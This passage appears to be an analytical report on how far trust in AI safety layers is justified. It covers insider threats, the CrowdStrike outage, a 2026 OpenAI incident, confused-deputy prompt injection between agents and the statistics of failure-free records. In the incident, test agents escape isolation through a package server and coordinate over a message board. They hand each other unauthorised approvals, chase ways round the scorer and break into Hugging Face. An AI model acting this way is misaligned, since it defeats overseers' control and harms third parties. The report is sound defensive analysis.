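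Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, give some evidence that guards can be dangerous insiders. In one database, guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. The figure may partly reflect how many guards such sites employ, so it doesn't show that hiring more guards increases theft. They also describe the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. After a series of death threats, officials sent extra security staff to her residence, mainly to prevent an attack from outside. Two of her guards, a long-standing bodyguard and a recent addition, killed her.

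Sagan's argument fails if one insider can't do much alone. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, compares forces of five and 20 guards, each facing three attackers. If one guard joins the attackers, the smaller force is in serious trouble, but the larger one should be little affected. A larger force also has enough guards for a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone.

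A two-person rule is weaker if the same attacker can reach both people. Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to open the vault together. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families and escaped with £26 million.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a guard force that grows while the capacity to supervise it stays fixed. Security improves at first, then falls before it reaches the desired level. The model assumes that infiltration becomes easier as supervision falls behind, so the result illustrates Sagan's argument without testing it against real guard forces. It also suggests that the argument is much weaker if supervision keeps pace with hiring. Bunn reports some evidence that supervision fell behind at certain American nuclear plants after 2001, including overtired guards, rushed hiring and weaker background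 checks.

Besides the risk from insiders, Sagan argues that guards may make less effort because they expect their colleagues to act. In his example, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard, so six guards are useless. Bunn shows that if each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current value, the force as a whole soon becomes almost 100% effective. No public data show which assumption is closer to the truth.

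A backup can also encourage people to take greater risks. Sagan interprets the 1986 Challenger disaster this way. Managers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets first supported a delay because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal. The cold had stiffened both seals. Other scholars blame political pressure or NASA's decision-making rules. The retailer made a similar choice when it decided that having a judge meant an employee no longer needed to approve commands.

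For the retailer, whether Sagan or Bunn is right depends on the component. Adding a judge that can only block commands is like adding a guard who works under a two-person rule, while adding a supplier that can replace software without anyone else's approval is like adding a guard who has a key to the vault.

### A security update that crashed millions of computers

A privileged component can do great damage without an attacker. The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that on July 19, 2024, the company sent out a routine update to Falcon's Windows version that made computers crash. More than 8 million of them kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

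Customers had given Falcon deep access to their computers because its job was to protect them. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* describes how the fault crashed the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there can stop the whole computer, whereas an ordinary program's errors usually stop only that program.

CrowdStrike also relied on its own validator, which was supposed to catch faulty updates. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash to a validation problem that arose after the company added a new way to detect attacks. The new type of update used 21 inputs, one more than Falcon's code supplied, so the program tried to read memory beyond the end of its input list. Earlier updates for the same feature had caused no outage. Converge Digest's *Crowdstrike posts Root Cause Analysis on July 19th Incident* (2024) dates them to March and April.

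The fault was obvious because the computers stopped working, and this also limited how long it could last. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors, the parts of Falcon installed on customers' computers, were back online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29. These figures don't measure customers' losses from the outage. CrowdStrike also says that an attacker could not have used the bug to gain extra privileges or run code.

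An attacker who controlled the same update channel would have had good reason to keep the computers running. Customers would then not have seen the outage that made this fault so easy to find.

### A package server that AI agents turned into a route out

In 2026, AI agents compromised a server inside OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in which the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The server ran Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and supplies them to other machines. Code often can't run without such packages, which is the usual reason for allowing access to a package server when other traffic is blocked. The isolation depended on the server doing nothing except storing and supplying packages.

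OpenAI's published account describes several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet. On June 27, staff investigating network scans found that agents in one test were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

On July 5 and 6, after staff discovered that the compromise gave administrator-level control of the server, OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the exposed credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes. These steps dealt with the server but not the agents' behaviour, and the managers in charge of the response did not yet understand the significance of the messages. The tests resumed on July 7. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI noticed suspicious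 activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day.

Unlike the CrowdStrike update, the compromised server caused no obvious breakdown, so its discovery depended on people interpreting small signs correctly. OpenAI had monitors that read the agents' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI based that estimate on applying the monitor to an incident it already knew about, and someone would still have had to stop the tests after an alert, which the staff on call had decided against in June.

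## How trust between AI agents spreads errors and authority

A false note in memory or a corrupted tool can mislead an agent. Another agent can also mislead it, even if nobody has tampered with either agent. At the retailer, the coding agent treats messages from the planning agent as tasks to carry out, which gives those messages more authority than anyone decided to give them.

The software treats any message under the planning agent's name as coming from the planning agent, even though Zou and colleagues found that agents often choose their own names. These messages also arrive through an internal channel, so nothing marks them as outside text. The coding agent applies weaker checks to them than to a user's requests, because its instructions are to complete the planning agent's tasks. Researchers reported in July 2025 that some language models carry out requests from a peer agent that they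 refuse when a user makes them.

Mistakes spread the same way. Suppose an employee asks whether the orders table is still in use, and the planning agent wrongly concludes that it isn't. It then tells the coding agent to empty "the unused orders table." The coding agent receives this guess as a fact, without the employee's question. If both agents run on the same model, the coding agent may well repeat the mistake instead of catching it.

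### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone induces to use its privilege on their behalf. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file, but its users don't. A user asks the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the billing data.

At the retailer, the coding agent can be the deputy. Suppose warehouse staff are allowed to send requests to the planning agent but not to delete orders. A worker asks the planning agent to clear the orders that are holding up the packing line. The planning agent has no access to the database either, so it writes a task, "delete all pending orders", and the coding agent carries it out using its own access.

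The database accepts the command because the coding agent is allowed to delete rows. The judge finds that the command matches the task. Nothing checks whether the warehouse worker was allowed to have those orders deleted, because the planning agent dropped the worker's identity when it rewrote the request. The worker in this example meant no harm, but an attacker could get the same result by putting a sentence in a supplier's email that the planning agent summarises.

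Verifying the planning agent's identity wouldn't help, since the planning agent did send the task. Removing the coding agent's permission to delete orders would help, but it may need that permission for legitimate work. The problem is that the coding agent uses the permission on behalf of somebody who doesn't have it.

### An experiment with assigned trust

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents give away more information when they trust each other more. In each of 19 scenarios, one agent holds secrets and another asks for its help. Six take place in companies, seven on a deep-sea archaeology project and six in a colony on Mars. The study collected 1,488 conversations between agents, called interaction chains, with no human taking part.

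The researchers set trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, partly through the wording of the agent's instructions. In one scenario, the manager of a gold company has dinner with a client called Jay, and the instructions include either "You don't trust Jay at all" or "you trust Jay very much". The trust level also controlled how strictly the system filtered what the agent disclosed and how much detail the agent gave.

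To measure leaks, Xu and colleagues defined the minimum information each task requires. A project manager preparing a budget needs only the team's total pay, so an answer that adds names and individual salaries exceeds the minimum. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the final answer exceeds that minimum. The researchers used a set of rules and a classifier to identify sensitive items.

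The table gives the rates for four models in AgentScope, one of three software frameworks that the researchers used to run the agents together.

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues also calculate "authorization drift", the variance of the three rates, to show how strongly the trust setting affects leaks. It is 0.024 for GPT and 0.078 for Llama-3-8B. A low value doesn't mean a system is safe. DeepSeek had its lowest drift, 0.007, in the AutoGen framework, but it leaked more often there than in the other two frameworks at every trust setting.

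Results for single scenarios vary a lot around the averages. In one AutoGen scenario, the rate fell from 80% at low trust to 40% at high trust. These single-scenario figures are noisy because the 1,488 conversations average only about four per combination of scenario, trust setting, model and framework in the results.

Some of the leaks may also have been reasonable. In another scenario, the gold warehouse is on fire, and the manager can't move all the gold without help from an employee, who needs the password to get in. With DeepSeek and GPT in AgentScope, the manager never leaked at low trust and always leaked at the two higher trust levels. Giving a trusted employee the password may be the right decision in a fire, but the strictest version of the measure allows no sensitive information to be shared. Across the experiment, urgent or unexpected requests led to over-exposure 41% of the time,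 compared with 20% for impersonation attempts. Xu and colleagues think the models found impersonation easier to recognise.

According to Xu and colleagues, higher trust also makes agents more successful at their tasks, so the trust that leads to leaks has a real benefit. Their evidence for this benefit is weak. The success rates they give for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite shows over-exposure.

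Two defences were tested separately. Splitting each secret among several agents lowered Llama-3-8B's leak rate at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%, because the measure counted some of the extra messages as slight exposure. Adding a "guardian" agent that coached the secret-holder and checked its answers lowered the high-trust rate to 36%. Secrets still leaked in more than a third of conversations, and a retailer that added a guardian would have to trust it too.

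### How assigned trust compares with trust in deployed systems

Deployed systems rarely have a trust setting. Xu and colleagues note that current multi-agent software often assumes some trust between agents without specifying how strong it is, what it covers or how to withdraw it. At the retailer, the nearest equivalent is the instruction telling the coding agent to complete the planning agent's tasks. That instruction may influence the model much as "you trust Jay very much" did.

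The experiment can't show how large the effect would be at the retailer. The filter on disclosures loosened as trust rose, so the design produced some of the increase. Xu and colleagues don't separate this part from the models' response to the wording. They also switched off tools, memory and network access, so their agents could reveal a password but couldn't run a command.

Deployed agents also act on each other's messages without being told to trust the sender, because nobody built a check. If the retailer's software doesn't record who made the original request, the coding agent can't distinguish a warehouse worker's request from a database administrator's, even if it has been instructed to trust nobody.

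### Agents that joined an attack they were not assigned

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no instructions to trust one another, because OpenAI intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

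Each agent had its own software-security puzzle to solve. Many puzzles were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. One agent left a request for help where others could read it, and within hours more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board.

Some agents soon gave orders, although nobody had authorised them to. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that could be traced to that coordinator. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting in its reasoning that this would be unauthorised. Then a different agent, which had no right to approve the action, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as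 authorisation and continued.

Any agent could post on the board under any name, so a name didn't prove who had sent a message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. METR found a case in which an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature could show only that the message came from whoever held the key, and it didn't give the sender any authority.

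The agents also spread a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. They had worked out answers that would have earned them full marks, but a published description of the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version had no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Agents did correct some of each other's errors, such as a false prediction of when their machines would restart.

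Obedience to other agents explains only part of what happened. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and counted every motive each one expressed. Ninety-seven mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. A few agents refused to take part. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 overstates how readily agents in general would join, because METR counted only those that used the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

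METR had to rely on AI for much of this analysis because the records were too long for people to read. It used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors and that it can't rule out deliberate deception. METR didn't check the counts of motives in detail.

### Isolation and missing safety layers

The incident is strong evidence that running agents in separate sandboxes does not guarantee isolation, since the shared package server was enough to connect them. The retailer should therefore find out what its components share. If the coding agent and the judge use the same log or file store, the coding agent may be able to send the judge messages through a channel no engineer designed.

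The incident is much weaker evidence about layers built to stop harmful actions, because OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, including the classifiers and automatic reviewers that protect its products. When OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI maintains that the production safeguards would have detected the incident.

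Like OpenAI's estimate for its monitor, these results come from the company's own tests after the incident, and the agents had no chance to adapt to the safeguards. METR didn't investigate how effective the safeguards were, but it thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions.

### Permissions that depend on measured trust

Software can measure and withdraw trust between agents instead of granting it by default. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller that gives agents short-lived permissions and recalculates them at every step. The controller keeps five scores for each agent, covering the reliability of its statements, its behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its accountability to others and its compliance with the institution's rules.

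The scores come from repeated checks. In the version that Nipu and colleagues tested, a failed check counts three times as much as a passed one. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks, its score settles at

ρ / (ρ + 3(1 − ρ))

An agent that passes 90% of its checks ends up with a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% with 0.125.

If the controller averaged the five scores, four good ones could hide a bad one. Suppose an agent scores 0.125 for reliability and 0.75 for everything else. Its average is 0.625, which is above the 0.55 that the tests required for a risky permission. Under a weakest-link rule, the overall score is simply the lowest of the five, so the agent would get 0.125 and lose the permission. Nipu and colleagues use a formula that can come as close to this rule as the designer wants:

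overall score = (w₁T₁ᵖ + … + w₅T₅ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here T₁ to T₅ are the scores, the weights w₁ to w₅ add up to 1, and p is a negative number. The further p is below zero, the closer the result is to the lowest score. With equal weights and p = −6, the value used in the tests, the agent in the example gets about 0.16, so being agreeable can't make up for statements that have become unreliable. The controller also lowers any score that depends on a failing one, so the result would be even lower.

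Nipu and colleagues tested the controller only in a numerical simulation, without running a language model. The simulated agent passed about 90% of its checks for 80 steps. Its reliability then dropped to 30%, but it still passed 93% of the checks on its behaviour. Over 400 runs, the controller withdrew the risky permission an average of 3.1 steps after the drop. The researchers also tried 20,000 random sets of scores and weights, and the overall score always stayed within the limits they had derived, as they had already proved it would.

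Withdrawing permissions this quickly may penalize honest agents. With the simulation's settings, three steps of unreliable answers would lower the expected reliability score only from 0.75 to about 0.68. This suggests that the overall score was already close to 0.55 before anything went wrong. If so, an honest agent could lose its permissions after a short run of bad luck. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often this would happen or measure the effect on task success. For the retailer, even three steps might be too slow, since a single command can empty the orders table.

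The method needs an informative check for each score. To measure the planning agent's reliability, the retailer needs some way to tell when that agent is wrong, and using another language model for this adds one more trusted component. A check that is too noisy to decide about a single message can still reveal a decline over many messages. But the method would do little about the confused deputy. A planning agent that faithfully passed on the warehouse worker's request could have excellent scores, because the scores describe the agent and not the person it is acting for.

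Research on a related problem suggests that restricting trust can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, studied which of the web pages, emails and files an agent reads should influence its actions. A defence that trusts only the user's request can block an attacker's planted instructions, but it may also stop the agent from using a password in the user's own file that it needs to book a table. Zhang and Lu report that an agent using CaMeL, a defence that bases its rules mainly on the user's request, completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a collection of 60 tasks and 560 attacks.

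Their own system starts with the user's request and adds outside information that a small language model marks as relevant to the task. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 4.4% and increased task completion by 10%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, task completion without attacks fell by only 1.67%.

These results may not carry over to messages between agents. A planted instruction is usually unrelated to the user's task, so a relevance filter can catch it. A mistaken task from the planning agent would pass such a filter, because the coding agent has no other description of its task.

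## What a record of good performance can and cannot show

A controller that adjusts an agent's permissions based on its past results relies on those results to predict what the agent will do next. The retailer relied on its judge's record in the same way when it stopped approving commands by hand because the judge had performed well. Statistics can measure how much trust a record has earned, but only under conditions that a safety layer often fails to meet.

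### How low a failure rate a clean record supports

Suppose a component fails with the same unknown probability p every time the system uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.001, a run of 10,000 clean uses would have a chance of about one in 22,000, so anyone who has seen such a run can reasonably rule that value out. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability:

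1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand clean uses support a bound of about 0.03%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of clean trials needed as 29 to get below 10%, 299 to get below 1% and 2,995 to get below 0.1%.

A record of 10,000 clean uses is compatible with a component that never fails and with one that fails once in 5,000 uses on average, so the bound is not an estimate of the failure rate.

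Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a calculation that gives the chance of future success directly. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after a year without a failure, there is an even chance of one within the next year. The retailer may have thought the risk was much lower when it stopped approving commands.

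### What has to stay the same

Both calculations assume that the component doesn't change. In Yang's tests, an older model answered many of the requests sent to a newer one. If a retailer's supplier did this, the retailer would be combining the records of two different judges. Repairs also change a component, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse the new fault could be.

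Restarting the count after each repair can be misleading. Suppose a judge fails on 1% of uses and attempted repairs don't change that rate. If the retailer restarts the count after every failure, it will need about 1,900 uses on average to get 300 in a row without a failure. Those 300 uses appear to support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate only because the retailer kept going until it had a clean run.

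To estimate how often the judge misses harmful commands, the retailer also has to count only the harmful ones, and most commands are harmless. Suppose the judge has handled 10,000 commands, of which 20 were harmful, and stopped all 20. At 95% confidence, the probability that the next command is both harmful and missed is below about 0.0003. But the upper bound on the share of harmful commands the judge misses depends only on those 20, and it is about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). A judge that misses 10.5% of harmful commands, as one did in Yang's tests, would have an 11% chance of stopping all 20.

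Repeated inputs can also inflate the count. If a nightly job sends the same 100 commands for 100 nights, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same command, the retailer has 10,000 clean uses but only 100 different trials. The effective sample size for predicting the verdict on a new command is closer to 100.

### When the inputs change

The bound also assumes that future inputs come from the same operational profile as past ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody could yet use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. In Yang's tests, for example, the rule layer missed far more harmful actions in a collection its rules had not been written to cover.

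A record can still support a bound if the change in the inputs is limited. Let P(x) be the old probability of input x, Q(x) its new probability, and f(x) the chance that the component fails on it. Suppose that no input has become more than w times as likely, so that Q(x) is at most w × P(x) for every x. Then

new failure probability = Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ w × Σ P(x) f(x) = w × old failure probability

After 10,000 clean uses, the bound on the new failure probability is about 3w/10,000, where w is the largest factor by which any command has become more common. If a database migration makes some commands up to 50 times as common, the bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. To keep the bound at 0.03%, the retailer would have needed 500,000 clean uses before the migration.

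This is a worst case, because it assumes that all the failures occur on the inputs whose share has grown most. If those inputs are easy, the failure probability could even go down. But when w has no limit, the record gives no bound on that probability. For example, if a command never occurred in normal use and now does, its share has grown by an infinite factor.

An attacker can make the inputs as different as possible from those in normal use. Suppose a judge always fails on a small group of commands, and these make up one in a million normal uses. The chance that none of them appears in 10,000 uses is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. Even after a million uses, the chance of a clean record would be 37%. An attacker who discovers the group can send only those commands, and the judge will fail every time.

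The record in this example is accurate, since the judge fails only once in a million normal uses. That is far below 0.0003, the upper bound on the failure rate that 10,000 clean uses can support. But the attacker has made some of the failing commands at least a million times as likely. Multiplying the bound by a million gives 300, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

Formal certificates have the same restriction. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that AI systems obtain a statistical certificate before deployment, which would put an upper bound on the probability of failure within a defined range of inputs. The certificate doesn't apply outside that range, so the system must detect inputs that fall outside it while it is running. For the retailer, this would mean recognising that a command is unusual even when someone has written it to look routine.

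### Why tests can't establish very low failure rates

For some systems, even a perfectly representative record would be too short to show that they are reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. On average, producing a single failure would take 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

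One failure would also be too few for a reliable test. Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that a test that stops at the first failure and wrongly rejects a good system 5% of the time would accept a system ten times worse more than half the time.

Finding and repairing faults during testing doesn't save enough time. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, removing six bugs reduced a program's probability of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

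Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly over time because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In their data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

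Strong prior beliefs can't make up for limited testing unless there is good evidence for them. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, each hour of testing without a failure adds one hour to the observer's median forecast of the time to failure. To reach a median of a million hours after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, an observer must have started with a median of 999,000 hours.

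A second safety layer makes the problem harder, because the retailer then needs to know how often both layers fail together. Butler and Finelli consider software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If two versions failed independently, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failures, so the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000.

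These arguments concern aircraft, and a retailer can tolerate a failure rate far higher than one in a billion. But even at one in a million, a supplier whose judge gives 100 million verdicts a day would have 100 failures a day. The retailer might also want to show a failure rate below the 0.0003 that its record supports. If its agent sends 200 commands a day, showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million uses without a failure, or about 41 years.

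### Faster tests and the problem of marking them

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month but can be tested on ten inputs a second, testers could demonstrate a failure rate in their one-in-a-billion range after 16 days. They thought this would rarely help, because real-time systems must produce results quickly and continuously, and slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

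A judge is much easier to test quickly than a flight-control program. It can read stored commands without waiting for an agent to write them, and many copies can run at once. If each copy gave one verdict a second, 1,000 copies would judge 3 million commands in 50 minutes.

Somebody still has to know the right verdict on each command. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after 20 years and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Doubts about the test itself then limit confidence in the result, because the equipment may not reproduce real conditions or the method for marking answers may be wrong. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that their test can't detect a certain kind of failure, running it a million more times will not reduce that doubt.

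The retailer can't have people mark 3 million verdicts, so it would probably use another language model. Because models tend to make the same mistakes, that model may mark some of the judge's wrong verdicts as correct.

Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can feasibly collect. Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million, while the requirement for a later reactor design was one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, showing that the later design meets its requirement would take 3 billion trials without a failure.

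According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### What assurance for AI lacks

Engineers of critical systems normally add other evidence to a test record, such as an analysis of how a program works, which can show that it meets its specification in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that this is rarely possible for behaviour that a model has learned, because nobody understands in detail how the model produces it. Developers have to treat the model as a black box and rely on random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think these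 methods "deliver very low confidence".

They distinguish how safe a system is from how confident people can be about its safety. A judge might have a very low miss rate that nobody can demonstrate. They also argue that moving from everyday reliability to the reliability of a critical system takes different methods, not just more of the same.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat safety as a property of a system in its surroundings. The US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. By this standard, a supplier's general test results for a judge would be only a starting point. The retailer would also need evidence about how the judge works with the retailer's own database, tools and staff.

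Bloomfield and Rushby's low confidence in red-teaming applies to cases where testers try many attacks and all of them fail. A successful attack is excellent evidence of a weakness, but to conclude from failed attacks that others will fail too, developers need some theory of how the attacks they tried are related to the ones they didn't. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI evaluation lacks such theories.

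### How trust weakens the record

A record of clean uses is really a record of uses in which nobody noticed a failure. People tend to check a machine less closely as it proves reliable, a tendency known as automation complacency. If they notice only a share d of the failures, and each failure has the same chance of being noticed, the 95% bound becomes about

3 / (d × n)

Suppose an employee at the retailer checks each of the first 1,000 commands the judge handles and finds no mistakes. She then checks a random tenth of the next 9,000 and again finds none. She has checked 1,900 commands in all, which supports a bound of 0.16%. A manager who counts all 10,000 would claim 0.03%. If she then stops checking, the bound stays at 0.16%, but the judge seems more and more reliable as uses without a reported failure accumulate.

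In Anthropic's study of people approving an agent's commands, the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from about 17% to about 5% as a session went on. If employees noticed 17% of a judge's failures, 10,000 uses with no noticed failure would support an upper bound of 0.18% on its failure rate. If they noticed only 5%, the bound would be 0.6%. The study is only indirect evidence about complacency, because the people in it were checking the agent themselves and may have become tired rather than more trusting.

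Lower attention also makes it harder to tell a good judge from a bad one. Suppose one judge fails once in 100,000 uses and another once in 1,000, and the retailer sees no failures in 5,000 uses.

| Share of failures that people notice | Chance of no reported failures, better judge | Chance of no reported failures, worse judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 78% |

If people notice every failure, the better judge is about 140 times as likely as the worse one to have a clean record. If they notice only 5% of failures, it is about 1.3 times as likely, so the retailer has learned almost nothing about which judge it has.

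Some failures may never be noticed. If the judge approves a query that copies customer records, the database keeps working and nobody complains. For failures like this, d is close to zero, and no number of further uses will produce a useful bound.

Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. They recommend asking how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it would also support the opposite claim. The retailer's clean year supports the claim that the judge is good, but it fits almost as well with the claim that nobody was looking. They also recommend that engineers write down each doubt about a safety claim, then either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

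### Where records remain useful

A record of good performance still has some value. The table below shows the chance that 10,000 representative uses will reveal a fault, if someone notices every failure.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | More than 99.99% |
| Once in 10,000 uses | 63% |
| Once in 100,000 uses | 10% |
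| Once in a million uses | 1% |

If a judge often blocks harmless queries or sometimes fails to return a verdict, the problem will show up within days. Faults like these probably account for most of the trouble a component causes in normal use, and a retailer would be foolish to prefer an untried judge to one with a long and well-checked record.

Many organisations can also combine their experience. Littlewood and Strigini note that the use of many copies has demonstrated very high reliability in some complex products. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. A judge with thousands of customers could build a long record quickly, although those customers' commands may differ from the retailer's.

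Most records contain some failures, and developers usually fix the ones they find. They then worry mainly about kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet. Statisticians first used the Good–Turing method for problems such as estimating the chance that the next animal will belong to an unseen species. Developers can use it to estimate the chance of a new kind of failure from the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

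A developer who keeps checking this figure and stops when it looks low enough may stop on a lucky result. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit that holds however often the developer checks. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checks. They also extend the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from that in actual use, and to failures labelled by an inexpensive but imperfect judge. However, the limit applies only to how often new failures occur, and one of them could still be the loss of the database.

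Stress tests can cover inputs that are rare in normal use. The retailer can write harmful commands itself and send them to the judge in a copy of the system. Suppose it tests ten types of harmful command, with 528 trials of each type, or 5,280 in all. If the judge catches every one, the retailer can be 95% confident that the judge's miss rate is below 1% for all ten types at once. The judge would then miss less than 1% of harmful commands for any mix of the ten types, provided that the attacker's commands within each type resembled those in the test. A determined attacker's commands might not, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

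Littlewood and Strigini doubt that stress testing can establish how reliable software is, though it helps find bugs. A bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 40, so testing it under a heavy load shows how it will handle lighter ones. Software has no such scale, so a judge that catches an elaborately disguised command may still miss a simple one. The tests are still worth running for the retailer, because a judge that misses 10% of harmful commands would almost certainly miss at least one in the first 50 tests, while a year of normal use might not reveal the problem.

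Evidence about how a component works can justify more confidence than its record alone, but the supplier's reputation adds little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is only 92%.

A component simple enough to analyse completely is more promising. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that proofs and careful development are evidence that a program has no faults at all, and don't directly support a particular failure rate. Suppose the retailer's engineers are 90% sure that the rule against dropping tables is free of faults, and that a faulty version would fail on 1% of relevant commands. After 300 tests without a failure, they can be 99.5% sure the rule is free of faults. If a faulty version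 would fail only once in a million commands, they would still be about 90% sure after the same tests.

Freedom from faults is valuable against an attacker because a rule that blocks every command of a certain kind will do so however often such commands arrive. Nobody can yet make this argument for a language-model judge. Even for a rule, the argument covers only what the engineers specified. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its specification, and that the failures have come from the requirements. The retailer's rule, for example, doesn't cover emptying a table.

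## Good records that hide conditional or deliberate misbehaviour

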